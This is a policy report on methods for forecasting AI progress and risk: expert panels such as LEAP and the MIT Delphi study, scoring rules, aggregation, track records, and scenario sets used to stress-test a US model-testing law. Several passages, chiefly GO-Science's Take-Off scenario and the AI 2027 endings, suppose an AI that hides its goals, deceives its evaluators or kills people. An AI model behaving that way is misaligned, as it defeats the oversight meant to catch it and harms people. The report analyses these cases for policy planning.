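Small errors in wording can spoil a question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments. An early LEAP report presented a figure as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, showed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would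 choose "rapid" in 2030. A panellist who expects 40% of her colleagues to choose it should answer 40%, even if she is certain that they will be wrong. The institute then revised its report, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

A precisely worded question can also exclude the event people care about. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

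The panel should include people who understand the models, experts in fields the models might damage or improve, such as hospital managers and virologists, and people who have made accurate forecasts in the past. The organisers should record who declined, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation.

Each expert then gives an estimate and reasons privately, before hearing anyone else's, because in an open meeting the most senior person tends to pull the others towards her view. In the Delphi method, the organisers show everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own over one or more further rounds. This lets experts correct their answer if they misread the question, or keep an unusual answer if they have a good reason for it. The answers usually move closer together, but people also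 drift towards a wrong majority, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Scoring forecasters

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about ten of them should happen. Calibration alone is a low standard, since someone who gives every event the historical average can be perfectly calibrated without telling events apart. The Brier score measures both skills:

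Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens scores 0.09 on that question, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports scores from the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, where superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Developers have replaced that model several times since.

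The Brier score is not much help in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 1% will score 0.0099 on average, and one who says 5% will score 0.0115. To detect this fivefold exaggeration reliably, an organiser would need about 200 independent questions of the same kind, and no such set of resolved questions exists for AI catastrophes.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft in the Netherlands, developed a way to weight experts by performance. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organisers know but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and equally often on either side of the middle value. With 20 test questions, the truth would ideally fall below the low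 value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once.

Suppose expert A's answers produce the pattern 1, 10, 8, 1 and expert B's produce 5, 5, 4, 6. The truth fell outside B's range on 11 of the 20 questions. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is 0.97 for A and about 0.00001 for B. He multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and the product sets the expert's weight. B would have almost no influence on the result, even if she were eminent in her field.

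Engineers have used the method for nuclear safety and volcanologists for eruptions, where they can find test questions similar to the one they need answered. Such questions are much harder to find for frontier AI. An expert's skill at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores may have little to do with her skill at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

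Most studies weight the experts equally, but researchers still have to choose a formula for combining the estimates. They can take the mean or the median, or they can pool the odds by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean and converting the result back to a probability. Here are five invented experts' estimates of the probability of one event, followed by two variations.

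| Estimates | Mean | Median | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 15.2% | 5% | 1.7% |

The most worried expert's estimate affects the mean strongly, while the most relaxed expert's hardly affects it. Both affect pooled odds, so one person who is nearly certain that nothing will happen can lower the result a lot. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. If a policymaker thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right model of the world, the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss. If she suspects that a few respondents were careless or wanted to make a point, the median is safer. Whichever she chooses, she should also ask for the individual answers, because a single figure such as 5% doesn't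 show that the panel was split between 0.1% and 50%.

The MIT Delphi study described next reports means, while LEAP mostly reports medians. When a few people give very high answers, the mean will be well above the median, so the two panels' figures would differ even if their views were identical.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They rated only the risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

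For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. She did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse.

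Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
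| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | at least 5% |

Mitigation lowered the estimates for every risk, but all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, not how far the whole panel could be from the truth. They overlap so much that the order of the first four risks could reflect who happened to take part.

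The experts also judged that the public and users of AI were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible for reducing the risks. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers is insufficient. The study offers little help in choosing further measures, because Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly. One expert may have imagined compulsory testing and another a voluntary code, so a senator could not cite the fall from 21.5% to 12% as the effect of her bill.

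### Whether the Delphi estimates are coherent

The definition of catastrophe covers events of very different sizes. American government agencies usually value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when assessing regulations. On that basis, preventing a million deaths is worth over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of America's yearly output, though it counts as "economic collapse" on the severity scale.

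Ordinary crime could add up to such a sum. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, LEAP's median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, which implies a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. The severity scale does not require losses to come from a single event, so an expert who attributed most of that crime to AI could reasonably have expected a "catastrophe" without imagining any disaster.

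The press has made the figure even more alarming. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the result as a 20% chance that AI will either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions", which leaves out the financial half of the definition. The headline is also wrong, because the five risks rank highest on average severity, not on the chance of catastrophe. Under business as usual, the chance of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals was about 17%, higher than for false information, which is one of the five.

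It is also unclear what the separate figures imply together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But the catastrophes are plainly not independent. A terrorist who makes a virus with AI's help would count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". An AI race and a failure of governance make other disasters more likely, and hardly count as separate disasters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world handles AI badly, that each of the 18 catastrophes then has a 50% chance, and that none can happen otherwise. Each has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is no more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Taken at face value, their estimates imply only that it is at least 21.5%, the figure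 for the largest single risk.

LEAP offers a check from a different panel. In May and June 2026, its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, or 25% if the one-in-four figure was meant to stand alone. The MIT panel's estimate of 21.5% is about the same, even though it covers a single category of risk with a death toll 20,000 times higher, while LEAP's covers *any* AI-driven event above its threshold. Part of the gap comes from comparing the MIT panel's mean with LEAP's median, and part from the intangible harms that LEAP left out, but these differences may not explain all of it.

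The survey format may have raised the MIT figures. People tend to spread probability across whatever boxes a form provides, and someone with no idea would put 20% in each of five boxes. That could explain why no risk fell below 5%, and why environmental harm after mitigation got 12%, an estimate from the smallest group of raters. The scale describes an environmental catastrophe as devastation across a continent or worse, and it is hard to see how data centres would cause that by 2030.

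Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven forecasting record, and that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For an estimate of 20%, that range runs from 2% to certainty. The study is better evidence of specialists' views than of the probability of a million deaths. It indicates which risks they think deserve attention, and that hundreds of them consider serious harm plausible within five years.

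### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of when AI will reach some general level of ability vary by decades, partly because the organisers define that level differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. It also asked when machines could fully replace people in every occupation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest,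 analyses a survey in which 421 participants answered much the same question as AI Impacts' first.

| Who | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Digest's participants, in Epoch AI | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |
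| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |

The first two rows come from the same survey. A machine that is better at every task could presumably take over every occupation, yet the medians are 69 years apart. The researchers surveyed clearly had no settled forecast to report.

LEAP's dates for AGI assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists, a condition newspapers often leave out. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts put the chance of AGI before 2039 at 25%, so their overall chance by then is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050. Both figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

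The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of very fast progress, expects AGI much sooner. According to Epoch AI, the project's co-author Eli Lifland had a median forecast of around 2031 at the time of a public exchange with Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI will take several more decades. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and see the combined estimate, the best-known question on general AI requires a system that can also assemble a model car, so a system that could do all office work but not control a robot would not qualify.

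For a three-year decision, forecasts of specific measurements are more useful than predicted dates for AGI. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The median expert also expected reported American cybercrime losses in 2028 to be $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses fast. A police chief can use those figures to plan staffing and later check them against the FBI's annual report.

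The panels also forecast benefits, though in less detail. In LEAP, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These respondents also thought a major AI-driven harm more likely than not by 2050, which is compatible with expecting a positive effect overall. But a forecast that the effect will be "somewhat positive" is weaker evidence than a forecast of a dollar figure, because it cannot be checked against an outcome in the same way.

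### The forecasters' record

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results so far, with 38 of the 172 questions resolved. The probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes show that the clearest errors on AI were all in the same direction.

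| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result 2.3% would receive a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. All four questions concern the same burst of progress in language models, so their results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

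The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. So forecasters do not always underestimate the pace of technological progress. Software can improve and spread within months, but a carbon-capture plant has to be built and needs a buyer. Forecasts of AI's effects on factories and hospitals may overestimate the pace of change in the same way.

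Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Still, where a long series of measurements exists, a policymaker should start from the trend and ask experts why it might not continue.

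Unlike most participants in the 2022 tournament, those in the AI Digest survey already expected fast progress when they made their forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
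|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

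The survey respondents predicted two benchmarks almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated the other two. They did worse on real-world outcomes, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. An outdated baseline in the survey explains part of the revenue error but, according to Epoch AI, not most of it. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so one year of results could not show which group was right.

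LEAP's record is short, but recent results have again come early. The experts' median forecast for the longest task horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a task horizon of 3.1 hours. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That is about 6% a year if the rate is constant. The apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came within a year. If the solution holds up, the panel's forecast implied that such an early result was unlikely, but one early result does not show that a 60% forecast for 2040 was wrong.

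In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Cooke's weighting would therefore have done little to settle the dispute. A ministry can identify good short-run forecasters and still not know whether to believe those who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% or those who put it at 10%. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, after the planning period ends.

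### Why experts disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The range of forecast outcomes would therefore still be wide even if all the experts agreed.

Experts disagree about AI risk partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. LEAP asked for the chance, by 2030, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Two people who agree on both figures but expect different speeds can therefore give estimates that differ about twelvefold. Evidence about capabilities can narrow this kind of disagreement during the next three years.

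Forecasters also disagree because they expect different effects from the same AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores mean for the real economy. Data on adoption, prices and output could settle that disagreement, but new benchmark results will not.

Experts also disagree about how society would respond. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, while others thought fast progress would leave too little time. There are few past cases to learn from, and a government's response to the forecast can change the outcome.

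The remaining disagreement can be very large. When the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people debate the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Specialists may know things that outsiders miss, but people who think AI is very dangerous are also more likely to become specialists in AI risk. A policymaker cannot tell from job titles alone which effect is larger.

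### Using a wide range of estimates

The first task is to make the estimates comparable by restating each one for the same event, period and condition, and noting whether it is a mean or a median. For example, the MIT panel's 21.5% over five years becomes about 13.5% over three if the annual risk is constant. This may remove much of the apparent disagreement, because the forecasters were answering different questions.

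The policymaker's next step is to find the probability at which her decision would change. Suppose a security programme would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss during the planning period. Counting only money, a $1 billion programme is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%, and a $20 billion programme only if it is above 40%. If credible estimates run from 5% to 25%, she can approve the first and reject the second without deciding which expert is right. The experts' disagreement matters for a $5 billion programme, whose threshold is 10%, and further research on the probability is worth paying for only in cases like that.

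A policymaker should not treat the midpoint of the range as the consensus, or automatically raise every estimate because forecasters have underestimated AI before. That record covers benchmarks and revenue, and is a reason to prepare for capabilities to arrive earlier than the median date. Almost no forecasting questions about deaths or gains in hospitals have been resolved, so the record doesn't show how to adjust those estimates.

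A government could also commission an elicitation on the choice it faces. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A panel on the proposed testing law could estimate serious incidents, delayed products and compliance costs by the end of 2029, first assuming that Congress passes the law and then that it doesn't. The difference between the two sets of estimates might not reflect the law's effect alone. Congress is more likely to pass a strict law after a bad incident, so experts may forecast more harm if the law passes even if they think it would help. The organisers can reduce this problem by asking the experts to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the bill passes.

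## Scenarios, crisis games and pre-mortems

Experts can put a probability only on events that somebody has thought to describe. For example, a government might restrict a dangerous model, and a month later a foreign company might give away an equally capable one. A forecasting panel will not cover that possibility if nobody asks about it. Policymakers use scenarios, crisis games and pre-mortems to find such events in advance and check whether their plans would still work. A scenario is an internally consistent description of a possible future, usually given without a probability.

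### How the British government builds scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, has produced two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. GO-Science built the first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, consulting more than 70 experts, and later published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains the method.

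The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but that nobody can predict well: AI's capability, who owns it and who can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. For each factor, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

The team then checked whether each outcome could plausibly occur alongside each outcome of the other factors, a technique known as morphological analysis. Five factors give 40 such pairs. If a pair is implausible, such as AI that has hardly improved and AI that runs most of the economy, all eight combinations containing it are eliminated. These checks cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, but did not vote on which were most likely. The team wrote a narrative for each of the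 five.

The 2026 update uses six uncertainties because GO-Science separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each one. A high score for distribution means many developers compete and most people can afford their best models. A high score for security means few serious accidents and little misuse, and a high score for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

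| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, firms give AI little autonomy, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, open-weight models nearly catch up, and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
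| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people still direct it, and allies share safety standards | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable but replaces many workers, and two American companies dominate | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, and the leading system hides its goals during an arms race | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

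The scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. Six factors with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios are a tiny sample, and a reader should check what they leave out.

The 2026 set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The 2023 set did include such a scenario, with a capability score of 5 and a use score of 2. GO-Science acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to wider use, and that this may be wrong. The economic evidence suggests that most firms will still not use AI in their core business at the end of 2029, so a policymaker ought to add the missing scenario.

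GO-Science also deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the 2023 set, but added Augmented Growth to the 2026 set to balance risks and opportunities better. The 2023 scenarios assumed no new government action, so that officials could test possible actions against them, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. A reader who took the 2023 set as a forecast would have concluded that AI was bound to go badly, when GO-Science had chosen to write about difficult futures.

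### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) covers only how capable AI will be. It rates AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and describes four trajectories.

| OECD trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 | Closest UK scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human support | None |
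| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people up to a month | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive work, as well as people or better | Take-Off |

None of the British scenarios from GO-Science resembles the first row, in which AI plateaus at roughly its late-2025 level. The OECD paper treats that plateau as plausible, so a policymaker who relied on GO-Science alone would miss a plausible case when testing her plans. However, the OECD trajectories do not cover who controls the models or whether countries cooperate, and a testing law depends on both.

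Both sets have aged quickly. The OECD paper uses information up to October 2025. METR's latest 50% task horizon is about a working week. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will pass a month's work in the summer of 2027, more than two years before the date in the third row. AI has already passed the level at which it stalls in the first trajectory, at least in software. Any plateau would now be higher, so the scenario needs rewriting.

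That does not mean the third trajectory is close. In that trajectory, AI does professional work in general, with considerable autonomy. METR's tasks are tidier than that work, and the best models still fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks. Anyone using these scenarios should therefore judge progress by several measures, including some from ordinary workplaces.

### Why neither body gives probabilities

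GO-Science's report leaves the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, arguing that more data or calculation cannot settle the question under deep uncertainty. The OECD paper also assigns no likelihoods, because it judges the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four trajectories. The experts its team consulted also had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

Probabilities would also be of limited use because of how GO-Science built its five scenarios. The real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government. GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so a minister would learn little about the future she will face from the probability of a scenario that assumes this.

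One objection is that readers will supply their own probabilities, probably by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. A reader who did this with the British set would put the chance of a take-off at 20%, a slowdown at 40% and a complete stall at zero. With the OECD set, the same reader would put the chance of an acceleration at 25% and a stall or slowdown at 50%, including 25% for a complete stall. These figures would reflect only how each team divided the possible futures into scenarios.

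Defenders of publishing scenarios without probabilities can reply that official probabilities would be worse. Ministers might plan only for the most probable scenario, and the probabilities would soon be out of date. The experts chose the scenarios for variety, so the number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't indicate how likely it is, and a publisher can simply warn readers of this.

That is a good reason not to print a probability beside each scenario, but it does not help an official decide how much to spend on preparing for each one. Departments end up weighting the scenarios anyway. GO-Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for the health and care system. The department wanted to know how the system would deploy advanced AI, so it reasonably took such AI as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.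 This in effect gave the two slow scenarios a weight of zero, so a hospital staffing plan that passed the exercise could still fail if the AI never became reliable enough.

A policymaker can avoid giving scenarios hidden weights by first testing her policy in each one without assigning probabilities. If the policy does well in all of them, she doesn't need probabilities. If the result depends on one feature of the future, such as whether AI can reliably do a month's work by the end of 2029, she can ask forecasters about that feature. That question can be resolved, unlike the question of whether a whole scenario such as Augmented Growth will happen.

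### Single stories told in detail

Some scenarios describe one future in detail instead of comparing several. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025 for the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI takes over its research and China steals one of its models. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control of its AI. In the other, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone.

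The detail forces the writers to work out an order of events, including who received which warning and why they ignored it, which a security score of 1 doesn't show. In *Europe 2031*, a similar story about Europe's failure to keep up in AI, a European Commission official hears alarming claims from people she finds calm and well informed. She tells nobody, because the claims would sound absurd in a Commission meeting. A reader who works in a ministry might recognise the problem and ask how such a warning would reach their own minister.

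People often judge a more detailed story to be more probable because the added events supply a cause, even though adding events cannot raise the probability of the whole. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though its event could not happen without the first group's.

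Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, makes a related criticism of that story. By her account, it depends on a chain of assumptions:

- AI will transform the economy within years.
- There will be no cheap way to build the best models.
- Europe's own models will stay too far behind.
- Washington and Beijing will ban open-weight models.
- Other countries will be able to cut off Europe's access.

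If a scenario depends on five assumptions, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%.

Frederike's stronger point is that *Europe 2031* vividly shows what could happen if Europe fails to act, but not what happens if Europe acts and the story's assumptions turn out to be false. Europe might then have spent billions and become more dependent on three American cloud companies. She reports that within weeks of the story's publication, participants in private policy meetings had moved towards buying access to frontier models at any cost. Her evidence is anecdotal, but one would expect a persuasive story to have this kind of effect.

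A low probability for one exact story does not mean a low probability for the danger it describes, because many other routes could lead to a similar result. For example, an AI race could begin even if China never steals a model. A policymaker should therefore ask which of a story's steps are essential to the outcome and which only make it more readable.

Stories may also favour harms over benefits. When GO-Science tested its first scenarios on members of the public, participants found the risks easy to imagine and the main opportunities harder to grasp. A small yearly gain in productivity is harder to turn into a story than a terrorist attack, which has a date and victims, even if the gain is worth more money.

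One advantage of a detailed story over a set of scenarios is that people can check its dates. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the story places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029, still within the planning period.

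The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and 2025 was the least unusual part of the scenario. Improvements in coding benchmarks are little evidence of whether a government would ignore a warning or an AI system would deceive its developers. Not everyone on the team regarded 2027 as their central forecast, and Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was later. The grading is good evidence that the team understood the near-term trend, but much weaker evidence for either of the scenario's endings. It also came before the faster progress of 2026, so a policymaker should not treat 65% as a fixed discount on the later dates.

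### A testing law in five futures

A stress test checks how a policy performs in each of several scenarios. The policy might be a simple version of the law that Congress is debating. From mid-2028, an outside evaluator would have to test each American frontier model before its public release, and a regulator could block a model that failed. Testing would take up to three months. The British scenarios suit a stress test of this law because they cover events worldwide. But GO-Science left only British policies out of the scenarios, so an American user has to check each one for American policies it already assumes, such as the partnership between government and AI companies in Take-Off.

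The entries in this table are judgements based on the scenarios.

| Scenario | Harm the test could prevent | Cost of the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Little, because defences already contain most harms | Small, because few firms depend on the newest model | After a market fall in 2028, small developers may struggle to pay for tests |
| Open Frontier | Some misuse of American models | Moderate | Foreign open-weight models escape it |
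| Augmented Growth | Some accidents and misuse | Large, because public services and firms rely on better models | Several countries may repeat the same test |
| Transformation Economy | Some misuse | Large, though workers gain time to adjust | It does nothing about unemployment |
| Take-Off | Possibly the most severe harm of all | Very large, including any lead over China | It comes too late, and the AI may deceive the evaluators |

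The law does fairly well in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. In Slow Burn, it achieves little but also costs little. In Augmented Growth, allied countries have already agreed on safety standards, so a developer could pass one test that all of them accept. In GO-Science's scenario, those standards follow dangerous incidents, and countries might learn the same lessons with less harm from an earlier testing law.

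In Transformation Economy, evaluators would correctly find most models safe. The worst damage comes from AI that works as intended and puts people out of work. The law would do what it was designed to do, but a government that had spent all its political effort on it would have no answer to the unemployment. Enforcement should be easy with only two dominant companies, unless they become too powerful for a regulator to refuse.

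The law has a more serious flaw in Open Frontier, where Chinese open-weight models are the standard choice in most of the world and an American regulator can't stop their release. Evaluators could still test each model as soon as it appears and tell hospitals, banks and water companies which weaknesses to repair first. Congress could easily add this duty to the law, but doing so would only reduce the damage, and the government would also need to pay for some of the repairs.

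The law performs worst in Take-Off. In that scenario, the American government receives the best systems first, its closest allies several months later, and the public several months after that. A test tied to public release would come after the system had spent months working inside the government and the company. The system hides its goals, incidents look like isolated faults, and the repairs appear to work. If the system passed the test, officials might trust it more than they would have without the test.

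The SAFE plan would fix the timing by requiring a test before a company uses a model internally. Evaluators would also need to keep examining the system after deployment, with access to its internal records. Even with both changes, evaluators could still miss deception, and a president might suspend the rule in an arms race. A policymaker who sees even a small chance of a take-off therefore needs other measures as well, such as limits on which critical systems AI may control.

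The two omitted cases change the assessment less, and both favour the law. If progress stalls, companies will release few new frontier models, and each test will remain valid for longer. If AI is very capable but few firms use it, the delay does little economic harm, while attackers, who adopt new models quickly, still pose a threat.

In the two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and the most dramatic changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029. Congress will therefore probably have to write the law before anyone can tell which scenario is unfolding. Amendments granting powers to test models before internal use and to examine foreign models would be easy to include now, but slow to add later if each needs a new act.

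Supporters and opponents would fill in the table differently. As a safeguard, each side can complete it separately, and then both can discuss the entries that differ. GO-Science similarly asks users to consider how officials, citizens or service providers in another country would read the scenarios.

Other organisations have tested longer lists of policies. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* selects twenty options that CFG judges to perform well in all five of its own scenarios, which range from a plateau to a take-off. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* compares forms of cooperation between America and Europe in four futures, defined by where AI creates value and how open advanced models are. It identifies two forms as likely to be worthwhile: making evaluations, tests and standards compatible, and protecting the supply of lithography, the technology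 for printing chips.

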